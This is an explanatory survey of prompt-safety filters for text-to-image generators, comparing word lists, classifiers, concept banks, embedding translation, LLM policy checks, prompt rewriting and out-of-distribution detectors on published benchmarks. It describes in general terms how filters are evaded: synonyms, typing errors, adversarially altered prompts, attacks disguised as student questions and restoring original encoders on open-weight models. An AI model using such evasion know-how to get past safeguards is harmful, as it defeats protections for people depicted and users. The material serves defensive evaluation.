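A word-list filter blocks any prompt that contains a forbidden word or phrase. It takes almost no computing time, and an operator can add a name within minutes of an incident and explain any refusal by pointing to the matching word. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the image services Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai appeared to use such lists.

They also tested a word list on prompts that a language model had written around 145 harmful concepts, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts. The list classified 89.5% of the prompts correctly when the harmful ones were written around the listed words, but only 48.2% after a language model replaced those words with synonyms. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts,

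$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate})$$

so a result below 50% means that the list blocked a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. Matching letters without regard to meaning can easily cause such false alarms. One of the listed concepts was "shoot", which also occurs in "a fashion shoot".

Blocklists work better for names than for themes, because a name like "Emmanuel Macron" has few synonyms, while violence has hundreds. Misspellings, nicknames and descriptions of the person still get through.

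### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a network trained on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each new prompt a probability of being harmful. NSFW-T (for "not safe for work") is an open example built on DistilBERT, a small language network, with a threshold of 0.5. Because a classifier uses whole sentences, it can catch a harmful prompt that contains no listed word.

However, it covers only the kinds of harm in its training data. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *GuardT2I* that the open classifier Detoxify detects pornographic text, threats, insults and identity-based hate, while Microsoft's Azure moderator mainly detects sexually explicit and offensive content. Many such tools look for abusive language, but a prompt usually describes a scene in neutral words. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, cite an earlier result in which a toxicity classifier flagged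 only 1.5% of the prompts in I2P, a collection of about 4,700 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, gathered from online communities.

Typing errors can also make a filter miss harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues' examples include a prompt about a relative turning into a fleshy monster at a family dinner. NSFW-T scored it 0.77, but scored five versions with random typing errors between 0.05 and 0.20. Across all the harmful prompts, typing errors lowered recall by only one to seven percentage points.

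To cover a new target, the developer has to collect examples and retrain the classifier. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new American president's name after an election. An operator could add that name to a word list the same day.

### A bank of forbidden concepts

A concept bank keeps the editable list but compares meanings instead of letters. The filter converts each listed concept $c$ and the prompt $p$ into embeddings and applies the rule

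$$\text{block } p \quad\text{if}\quad \max_{c \in C}\ \cos(h_c,\, h_{p,c}) > \gamma$$

where $C$ is the list, $h_c$ the embedding of the concept, $h_{p,c}$ the embedding of the prompt when compared with that concept, and $\gamma$ the threshold. One match is enough to block the prompt. The table applies the rule to three concepts, with invented similarities and a threshold of 0.6.

| Prompt | Murder | Nudity | Drug use | Decision |
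|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a man gets murdered" | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Block |
| "a man with stab wounds lies dead in an alley" | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.30 | Block |
| "a man gets kissed" | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Allow |

The second prompt contains none of the listed words, so a word list would have allowed it. If the operator deleted "murder" from the bank, all three prompts would pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block the kiss prompt for its similarity to nudity.

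Each added concept also makes a false match more likely. If a harmless prompt had a 0.01% chance of matching each concept, and the matches were independent, a bank of 578 concepts would block $1 - 0.9999^{578}$, or about 5.6%, of harmless prompts.

Ordinary CLIP embeddings work poorly for this comparison because they represent the whole sentence, and "a man gets murdered" has most of its words in common with "a man gets kissed". Latent Guard therefore adds a small trainable network to the generator's text encoder, which itself stays unchanged. The network gives each word of the prompt a weight that depends on the concept under comparison. In simplified form,

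$$h_{p,c} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q_c \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_c \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_c$ comes from the concept, $k_j$ and $v_j$ come from word $j$ of the prompt, and $d$ is their length. When the concept is "murder", the word "murdered" should get most of the weight.

To train this network, Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts around each concept and then rewrite each one without it, so that "murdered" might become "kissed". The training pulls the concept's embedding towards that of its unsafe prompt and pushes it away from the rest. In its usual form, the quantity to minimise for a concept $c$ with unsafe prompt $u$ is

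$$L_c = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{c,u}/t)}{\exp(s_{c,u}/t) + \sum_{n}\exp(s_{c,n}/t)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, $t$ is a constant, and $n$ runs over the safe rewrite and all the other prompts in the training batch. Without the safe rewrites, AUROC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, probably because the network could succeed by matching the subject of a sentence instead of the harmful part.

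The next table gives accuracy on the 145 concepts that Liu and colleagues left out of training but added to the list for the test. An attack program wrote the altered prompts by replacing the harmful concept with text that had nearly the same effect on the embedding.

| Filter | Listed concept | Synonym | Altered by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Similarity of ordinary CLIP embeddings | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
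| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Latent Guard took about a millisecond to compare a prompt with 578 concepts, because it reuses the embedding that the generator has to compute anyway. The language model took 383 milliseconds.

Accuracy was lower on prompts from other sources, at 79.4% on the Unsafe Diffusion set and 70.1% on I2P mixed with ordinary captions, even though Liu and colleagues chose a new threshold for each set. When they removed a random half of the concepts, accuracy fell to 60.0% and 62.9%. An operator can change what the filter blocks by editing the concept list, but protection depends heavily on which concepts it includes.

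Zhang and colleagues have since replaced the single closest concept with two groups of examples. Their filter finds the stored harmful and harmless prompts nearest to the new one, and a small classifier uses both distances to decide whether to flag it. An attacker can quite easily make a prompt less similar to one harmful concept, but making it resemble a whole group of harmless prompts should be harder. When the filter flags a prompt, the system blurs the part of the picture that matches the harmful examples. Together, the filter and blurring removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in unprotected pictures, compared with 71% to 75% for Stable Diffusion's own image checker. These figures do not separate the filter's effect from that of the blurring.

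### Translating the embedding back into text

GuardT2I translates a prompt's embedding back into ordinary language and checks the translation, to catch prompts whose embedding is more explicit than their wording. Yang and colleagues modified a language model to take the generator's embedding as input, then trained it on 10 million captions of web images to predict each caption word by word from its embedding. They left explicit captions in the training data so that the model could also produce explicit translations.

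The filter then searches the translation for 25 forbidden words and measures how similar the translation is to the original prompt. In the published examples, harmless prompts came back almost unchanged, with similarities of 0.90 to 1.00. Attack prompts had similarities between 0.01 and 0.37, because their translations described sexual scenes that the original wording had hidden.

Across six sets of attack prompts, some written by people and some by programs, GuardT2I had an average AUROC of 96.8%. Amazon's moderation service averaged 87.5%, Microsoft's 77.2% and Detoxify 73.2%. The GuardT2I paper gives OpenAI's average as 91.5%, but the six results it reports for OpenAI average 90.5%. When set to catch 95% of attacks, GuardT2I wrongly flagged an average of 19.3% of harmless prompts, with rates from under 1% to 42% across the six sets. Attackers who adapted their prompts to GuardT2I succeeded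 in 9% to 16% of attempts, or up to 24% with twice the search time.

On four of the sets, the similarity check alone averaged 94.6% and the word list alone 59.7%. This suggests a weakness with plainly worded requests. If someone asks in clear English for a fake photograph of a politician, the translation should match the request, leaving only the 25 listed words to block it. Yang and colleagues report such a failure with a fake news picture of Donald Trump and suggest adding his name to the list.

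Latent Guard and GuardT2I each depend on a particular text encoder. A company has to retrain them if it moves to a generator with a different encoder, such as the language models used in newer systems.

*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) compared Latent Guard and GuardT2I with newer methods. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, images generated from I2P prompts had an average inappropriateness score of 0.36 without protection, 0.16 with Latent Guard and 0.09 with GuardT2I. On a later version of Latent Guard's own dataset, both filters lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.07 or less. Latent Guard was therefore much weaker on prompts collected from users than on artificial ones like those in its training data.

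### A language model with a written policy

An operator can write rules in plain English and ask a general language model whether a user's prompt breaks them. To get a score with an adjustable threshold, SPOT asks the model to choose between A for safe and B for unsafe, then uses the probabilities of the two letters. If the model gave B a probability of 0.6 and A 0.2, for example, the score could be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

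This approach can handle exceptions that are hard to express as a list, such as allowing a medical diagram but refusing a sexual pose. The operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph. In Liu and colleagues' test, a small 7-billion-parameter model with no special training for the task did better than Latent Guard on prompts altered by an attack. The attack had changed only the harmful concept, so the rest of the sentence may have revealed it. The main drawback in 2024 was cost, but OpenAI's current image system begins with a language-model check.

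A language model's ratings of prompts depend heavily on the wording of the policy it receives. Kim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, a five-level scale for rating how harmful the picture produced by a prompt would be. They used the ratings to check translations, not to block requests. The scale covered violence, sexual content, drugs and illegal acts, but did not mention copyright or real people. The 2,216 prompts that the test counted as harmful averaged only 2.64 out of 5, compared with 1.01 for harmless ones. The harmful prompts included 597 about cartoon characters, logos and political figures. If the model had given all of these the lowest rating, the remaining harmful prompts would have averaged 3.2.

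Ratings also varied somewhat with wording. After other models translated the harmful prompts into a dialect and back, 88% to 92% kept the same rating, depending on the dialect, and nearly all the others moved by one level. A one-level change could decide whether a request near the threshold is blocked.

### Three filters on the same test

Kim and colleagues tested NSFW-T, Latent Guard and OpenAI's moderation service on those 2,216 harmful prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and on 2,400 harmless descriptions of everyday photographs. The results below are for standard English, and the rates change for other dialects. The last column is calculated from the first two.

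| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% of requests are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | 15.6% | 4% |
| Latent Guard | 37.3% | 3.8% | 9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 30.0% | 0.2% | 59% |

The filters were not built for all the harms in the test. The harmful prompts fall into these groups:

| Subject | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Blood, weapons and disturbing scenes | 663 |
| Drugs, theft, illegal trade and other crime | 554 |
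| Cartoon characters and logos | 400 |
| Sexual content | 204 |
| Political metaphors | 198 |
| Political figures | 197 |

Yang and colleagues list five subjects for OpenAI's service: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. None of these covers a politician shaking hands or a drawing of Elsa. The two groups of prompts that fit the list best, sexual prompts and those with blood, weapons or disturbing scenes, total 867. The service blocked 665 prompts overall. If all of them were in those two groups, its recall there was 77%, so its overall recall of 30% may reflect its intended coverage more than its accuracy.

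NSFW-T sorts text into only two classes, and its name suggests it is meant mainly for sexual or otherwise explicit material. Yet at least 1,383 of the 1,587 harmful prompts it blocked were not sexual, since the test set had only 204 sexual prompts. It also blocked 374 ordinary photograph descriptions, so its high recall seems to come partly from blocking many prompts regardless of content.

Latent Guard covers the concepts on its list. The examples in its paper include murder, physical abuse and fascism, but no characters or politicians. An operator could add "Elsa" without retraining, but this could work only if the text encoder had learned what the name refers to, and Liu and colleagues did not test the method on names.

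Each filter ran only at its usual threshold. The harmless prompts were easy to classify, since they described animals, food, landscapes, homes, people and vehicles. Prompts for artistic nudes, war reporting or breast-cancer leaflets would probably be wrongly refused more often. *InGuard* notes that existing benchmarks lack graded prompts near the boundary of what a policy allows.

### Why a harmless prompt can give a harmful picture

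Because the picture also depends on the generator and its starting noise, Lee and colleagues define the risk of a prompt as an average over all the pictures it might produce:

$$u(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G(\cdot \mid c)}\,[U(x)]$$

Here $G$ is the generator and $U(x)$ scores the harmfulness of picture $x$ from 0 to 1. A prompt that is harmless by any reasonable standard can still have a risk of 0.008, about the rate for the ordinary news captions in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' experiment. If a service returns four pictures per request, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being harmful, about 3.2% of these requests will produce at least one harmful picture.

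Benchmarks can leave out prompts that only occasionally produce unsafe images, which are the hardest for a prompt filter to handle. Six-CD, a set of test prompts that *InGuard* describes, keeps a risky prompt only if at least four of five images made from it are unsafe.

The same prompt can also be riskier in one generator than in another. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that image generators built on multimodal language models, which process both text and images, produced unsafe pictures more readily than the diffusion models they were compared with. A prompt that was safe on an older generator may therefore need to be retested on its successor.

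A generator may also have learned associations that its users don't expect. One example prompt in GuardT2I describes a woman in shorts on a chair, in the style of a named illustrator. The translation of the prompt's embedding begins "A nude girl". The prompt doesn't mention nudity, but its embedding apparently encodes it, perhaps because the encoder learned to associate that style with nude pictures.

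### Changing the request instead of refusing it

A company can also rewrite a risky prompt and still return a picture. When the filter has made a mistake, this frustrates the user less than a refusal. Zhang and colleagues point out that each refusal helps an attacker find the filter's limits, so rewriting also gives attackers less information. An early method, POSI, trained a small language model to turn harmful prompts into safe ones. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) contrasts POSI with GuardT2I, which rewrites prompts only to decide whether to block them.

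SPOT uses a general language model to propose several rewrites of a prompt $c$, and chooses the rewrite $c'$ with the lowest value of

$$J(c') = d(c, c') + \alpha \max(0,\ \hat{u}(c') - \tau)$$

where $d$ is the difference in meaning, $\hat{u}$ the language model's estimate of the risk, $\tau$ the highest acceptable risk, and $\alpha$ the weight on safety. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 2. A light rewrite with a difference of 0.2 and a risk of 0.4 scores 0.8, while a heavier one with a difference of 0.5 and a risk of 0.05 scores 0.5. SPOT would choose the heavier rewrite. The generator then draws it, and a vision-language model checks the picture.

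If the picture fails, SPOT tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. It returns the last picture even if that one also fails. A company using the method should refuse the request instead.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT lowered the average inappropriateness score on I2P from 0.36 to 0.06. Lee and colleagues also prove that to reduce the risk from $u$ to $\tau$, any method must change the probabilities of the possible pictures by at least $u - \tau$. If 60% of a prompt's pictures are harmful and the company accepts 10%, the method must replace at least half of the generator's usual output for that prompt. It doesn't have to change the output for prompts that are already below the limit.

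Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, leave the words alone and add a learned safety embedding $v^*$ to the input. A small classifier estimates the prompt's toxicity $\gamma$, from 0 to 1, and the system adds $\gamma v^*$, so that harmless prompts change very little. To train $v^*$, the researchers used 572 harmful prompts with safe rewrites by GPT-4o. They minimised

$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{n} - n_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2 - \lVert \tilde{n} - n_{\text{harmful}} \rVert^2 + M\right)$$

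Here $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{harmful}}$ are the noise the generator predicts for the rewrite and the original, $\tilde{n}$ is its prediction for the original with $v^*$ added, and $M$ is a margin. This moves generation towards the safe version. A second term keeps $v^*$ from disturbing the safe prompts.

PromptSafe reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 38.2% to 2.4%, compared with 6.2% for an earlier method of fixed strength, and generation took no longer. However, the same kind of image checker was used to select the training pairs and score the results, so the scores may overstate PromptSafe's effectiveness.

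Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrain the text encoder itself. If $\tau_0$ is the original encoder and $\tau_s$ the new one, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\,\lVert \tau_s(p) - \tau_0(p) \rVert \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\,\lvert \cos(\tau_s(p), \tau_0(p)) \rvert$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were. The second rotates the embeddings of unsafe prompts 90 degrees from their original direction, so that the generator draws something unrelated. Direction matters more than length, since for changes of equal size, rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of nude body parts, while lengthening them removed 35.7%.

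SafeText's encoder removed at least 98.4% of nude body parts in every test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and at least 90.2% on five other generators. Pictures from safe prompts still changed noticeably, but less than with six competing methods. On LPIPS, where 0 means two pictures look the same, SafeText scored about 0.21 and the others at least 0.50. SafeText covers only sexual content and nudity, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can put the original encoder back.

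Rewriting a prompt is riskier when the harm comes from who appears in the picture. SPOT instructs its language model to keep the key people and objects and change only the unsafe details. A request for a nude picture of a named actress could therefore produce a clothed picture of her in a scene that never happened.

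## Flagging prompts that differ from ordinary requests

The prompt filters described so far depend on a list of harms or a collection of harmful examples, so a new kind of harmful request can get past them until the developer adds it. Some researchers instead train a filter on harmless requests only. The filter learns what these look like and flags any prompt that lies far from them. The technical term for such a prompt is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data behind the filter. (PUNC estimates how well a generator knows a subject, whereas these filters compare a prompt only with other prompts.)

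### Distance from the average prompt

The simplest version converts many harmless prompts into embeddings, takes their average $\mu$, and measures the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance from $\mu$ to each new prompt. This ignores the fact that harmless prompts vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for it:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

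Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the harmless embeddings spread in each direction. Suppose they typically spread 10 units along one axis and 1 unit along another. A prompt at a Euclidean distance of 5 from the average has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it lies along the wide axis and 5 if it lies along the narrow one.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, compared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944. But this comparison was only an illustration, and the advantage did not carry over to their main tests. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.73.

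Distance from the average is also a crude measure because few ordinary prompts lie near the average. An embedding may contain 1,024 numbers, and small deviations in many of them add up to a large distance. In a sample of 10,000 safe texts, 90% lay in a thin shell around the average, so a prompt much closer to the average would be unusual too.

### Comparing a prompt with its neighbours

Ganguly and colleagues' system, T3, examines each prompt's nearest neighbours in a reference set of about 40,000 instructions and questions to chatbots, taken from public collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn every prompt into an embedding, because one may pick up an oddity that another misses.

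Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the reference prompts and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ a batch of new ones. Around each reference prompt, T3 draws a ball $B(x_i)$ just large enough to reach its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. Around each new prompt, it draws a ball $B(y_j)$ that reaches the $k$ nearest of the other new prompts. Four measures describe how the two sets of balls overlap:

$$\text{precision}(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ lies in at least one } B(x_i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{density}(y) = \frac{\#\{i : y \in B(x_i)\}}{k\,m}$$

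$$\text{coverage}(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } B(y) \text{ contains at least one } x_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{recall}(y) = \frac{\#\{i : x_i \in B(y)\}}{m}$$

Precision and recall describe the position of a single prompt here and are unrelated to a filter's error rates.

In a two-dimensional example with $k = 1$, four reference prompts form a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each one's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, so each ball has radius 1. The batch contains two ordinary prompts, P at (0.4, 0.5) and Q at (1.1, 0.5), and two strange ones, R at (4, 4) and S at (4, 4.5).

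P lies inside all four reference balls. Its own ball reaches Q, 0.7 away, and contains the two corners on the left. R lies outside every reference ball, and its own ball reaches only as far as S, so it contains no corners. If S were missing from the batch, R's nearest neighbour would be Q, 4.5 away, and R's ball would include the corner at (1, 1).

| Prompt | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
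|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| R, with S in the batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, without S | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Four measures from three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 then learns which combinations of these numbers are normal, using safe prompts only. To do so, it splits the reference set in half and measures one half against the other. One version fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves with weights $\pi_c$, and scores a prompt's 12 numbers $T$ by how improbable they are:

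$$\text{score}(T) = -\log \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(T;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

The other version uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples.

In the example, R looked more ordinary on recall and coverage when no similar prompt arrived with it, because both measures depend on the other prompts in the batch. This is a practical difficulty on a live service, where a harmful prompt may arrive among thousands of harmless ones, while the benchmarks contain many harmful prompts of the same kind. When the researchers used only precision and density, which do not depend on the batch, the FPR95 rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

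### How many harmful prompts T3 catches

On OffensEval, T3 had an FPR95 of 2.0%. Ganguly and colleagues compare this with 75.2% for the "best baseline", a trained classifier called DuoGuard. But in their results, two other filters had lower rates than DuoGuard, with 53.2% for PolyGuard and 51.7% for Google's Perspective API. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, Perspective had a lower rate than T3, at 14.1% against 17.2%.

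The paper defines FPR95 in the usual way, but its percentages appear to swap harmful and harmless prompts, giving the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it allows 95% of harmless ones. In a test with 250 harmless prompts and 46 attacks, the published rate is 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 attacks but not a whole number of the harmless prompts. In another test, with 1,500 harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones, the rate is 22.17%, which is 133 of the harmful prompts but again not a whole number of the harmless ones.

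On this reading, T3 caught 98% of the offensive posts at a false-positive rate of 5%. That is a good result, but if 1% of requests were harmful, only about 17% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

The table uses the same reading and shows the one-class version of T3. The first two collections contain social-media posts, and the others contain requests to chatbots.

| Harmful prompts | T3, AUROC | T3, harmful prompts missed | DuoGuard, AUROC |
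|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2% | 0.83 |
| Davidson | 0.99 | 4% | 0.89 |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17% | 0.82 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% | 0.68 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% | 0.80 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 88% | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 88% | 0.84 |

### Harm or style

T3's safe examples are instructions to chatbots, so a filter could separate them from social-media posts by style alone, even if none of the posts were offensive. Testing the filter on harmless posts from the same networks would check for this, but Ganguly and colleagues do not report such a test. T3 does much worse on most of the collections where the harmful text is also addressed to a chatbot. On BeaverTails and XSTest, it is only a little better than guessing and clearly worse than DuoGuard.

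AdvBench is an exception, since it consists of instructions and T3 still ranks them well. But two collections of instructions can also differ in their phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models to distinguish AdvBench and similar collections from Alpaca or Dolly, two of T3's sources of safe text. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged most of these harmless sentences, and accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The experiment shows that phrasing alone can distinguish these collections, but it does not prove that T3 makes the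 same mistake, because it tested trained classifiers rather than T3.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the same problem across 18 collections of chatbot and agent prompts. A classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. If a collection is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, recognising it is enough to label its prompts correctly. Harm classifiers' AUROC was 8 to 16.5 percentage points lower on collections they had not seen in training.

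Subject matter can have the same effect as style. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, but the safe prompts in that test were general. Ganguly and colleagues also report that nearly every method can tell mathematics problems from texts about cooking or philosophy, a distinction that doesn't involve harm.

They also ran one test in which both sides came from the same source, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers called hh-rlhf. No method did much better than guessing. They attribute this to the preferred answers, many of which contain profanity, and argue that T3 works when the safe examples really are safe. (According to the paper's appendix, hh-rlhf also supplied a quarter of T3's usual safe examples.)

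T3 also had an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 prompts from HILL, an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. However, the safe prompts came from Dolly, so T3 could again have recognised the attack's characteristic phrasing. Testing T3 on harmless questions rewritten by the same method would have shown whether it did.

### A boundary in hyperbolic space

T3's researchers did not test it on image prompts. The closest equivalent for image generators is HyPE, which Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues built for systems that connect text and pictures (*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, 2026).

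In hyperbolic space, the amount of room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits branching hierarchies, with general ideas near the centre and more specific ones further out. HyPE represents a prompt as a point $x = (x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n)$ on a curved surface:

$$-x_0^2 + x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2 = -\frac{1}{K}, \qquad x_0 > 0$$

The constant $K$ sets the curvature. The origin of the surface is the point $(1/\sqrt{K}, 0, \dots, 0)$, and the distance to it along the surface depends only on $x_0$:

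$$d(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\,\text{arccosh}\!\left(\sqrt{K}\,x_0\right)$$

HyPE allows a prompt if $d(x)$ is at most a learned radius $R$ and flags it otherwise. For example, with $K = 1$, if a prompt's coordinates other than $x_0$ form a vector of length 1, then $x_0 = \sqrt{2}$ and the prompt lies 0.88 from the origin. If that length is 3, the distance is 1.82. A radius of 1.5 would allow the first prompt and flag the second.

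HyPE finds the radius from $N$ harmless training prompts. Let $e_i$ be the distance by which prompt $i$ lies outside the boundary, or 0 if it lies inside. HyPE chooses the $R$ that minimises

$$\frac{R^2}{2} + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{\nu N}$$

The first term shrinks the boundary, and the second penalises harmless prompts that fall outside it. The two effects balance at the minimum, where the share of harmless training prompts outside the boundary is about $\nu R$. With the chosen $\nu = 0.0325$ and a radius of 1, that share would be about 3%.

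HyPE learns only one number, $R$, and learns it from harmless prompts, but harmful examples were used in two other steps. Maljkovic and colleagues chose $\nu$ by trying different values on a set that included harmful prompts. More importantly, the text encoder already places harmful prompts further from the origin. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, trained it to do this with matched harmless and harmful examples, treating each harmful example as a special case of its harmless partner. The harmful examples came from 20 listed categories, including nudity, violence, drug use and theft. HyPE therefore still depends on a list of harms through its encoder, and that list does not include deceptive likenesses or copyrighted characters.

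Maljkovic and colleagues used six collections of image prompts and captions. ViSU, MMA and SneakyPrompt pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, which controls for subject matter much better than T3's tests did. I2P* is a selection of sexual and violent prompts from I2P, NSFW56k contains captions of explicit pictures, and COCO contains captions of everyday photographs. The paper gives precision $P$ and recall $r$ for the paired sets. Because these have equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the false-positive rate is $r(1-P)/P$.

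| Test set | Size | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 5,000 pairs | 98% | 2% |
| MMA | 905 pairs | 92% | 2% |
| SneakyPrompt | 182 pairs | 93% | 44% |
| I2P* | 340 harmful | 66% | |
| NSFW56k | 56,000 harmful | 99% | |
| COCO | 30,000 harmless | | 1% |

The ViSU result is the least informative because both the encoder and the boundary were trained on other examples from ViSU. I2P* is a harder test, and HyPE caught 66% of its prompts, compared with 35% for Latent Guard and 26% for GuardT2I. A trained text classifier caught 65%, but it also blocked 39% of the COCO captions, while HyPE blocked 1%.

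HyPE blocked almost half of the harmless prompts in the SneakyPrompt set, which include "A woman in red lingerie is dancing with a man". The filter works well on plainly innocent captions but blocks many harmless requests that are borderline.

A companion method, HyPS, rewrites the prompts that HyPE flags. It estimates how much each word contributed to the flag, then deletes the most influential words or replaces them with antonyms, such as "clothed" for "naked". If a word has no antonym, a language model can suggest a substitute. HyPE accepted 85% of the prompts after deletion and 65% after replacement with antonyms and the language model's substitutes, but replacement preserved more of the original meaning. Because HyPE was also used to check the rewrites, these percentages do not measure how many of the resulting pictures were safe. The method is less suited to blocking copyrighted characters,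 because a name such as "Elsa" has no antonym and replacing it would change the subject of the picture.

### Common requests can be harmful

The odds that a prompt $x$ is harmful depend on how often it occurs among both harmful and harmless requests:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{harmless})}$$

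A filter trained only on harmless requests estimates $p(x \mid \text{harmless})$ and blocks $x$ when this is low. It doesn't estimate $p(x \mid \text{harmful})$, so it can't tell whether $x$ is more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain actor's name appears in 1% of harmless requests and 20% of harmful ones, while medieval looms appear in 0.001% of harmless requests and 0.0001% of harmful ones. The actor's name multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 20, and the loom divides them by 10. The filter would flag the loom rather than the actor, because looms are rarer in harmless requests.

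Requests for people and characters are common. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) grouped the vocabulary of prompts from February 2024 into 81 topics, which include anime and other characters, male and female names, lingerie and explicit sexual content. If a company trains its filter on all of this traffic, the filter will treat such requests as normal. If the company removes the unwanted requests first, it still needs a list of the people, characters and acts to exclude. Even then, a prompt for Elsa on a frozen lake could differ very little from one for an unnamed princess in the same setting.

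The opposite error is also likely if the harmless examples do not resemble real requests. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found that users' prompts differ clearly from the captions in LAION, a large public collection used to train image generators. HyPE learned its boundary from plain descriptions such as "a tiled bathroom with a toilet and sink inside of it". Its low false-positive rate on similar captions from COCO is therefore weak evidence of how often it would refuse real users, who add names, camera terms and artistic styles.

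A better encoder could place more of the harmful prompts far from ordinary ones, but it is hard to know in advance which differences the encoder needs to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above guessing, because the training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats. In larger classifiers, using only the most informative directions in the embedding raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the outliers, and directions that helped detect one kind of outlier worsened detection of others. T3 uses general-purpose text encoders, which represent more distinctions than a classifier with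 three categories, so this problem may affect it less. It still has no means of identifying which differences matter to a film studio, such as the difference between Elsa and an unnamed princess.

### Over-refusal and other languages

Ganguly and colleagues answer part of this criticism by testing T3 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful and that chatbots often refuse. T3 separated them from harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. When T3 allowed 95% of the harmless prompts, it missed 22% to 25% of the harmful ones, depending on the version. DuoGuard missed 44%, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15%.

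For this test, the researchers trained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, so the result does not show that a filter trained on general text would tolerate difficult but harmless requests. It suggests that a company can reduce wrongful refusals by collecting such requests from its own service and adding them to the safe examples. Collecting them need not take long, since T3 worked well on most of the benchmarks with 500 safe examples.

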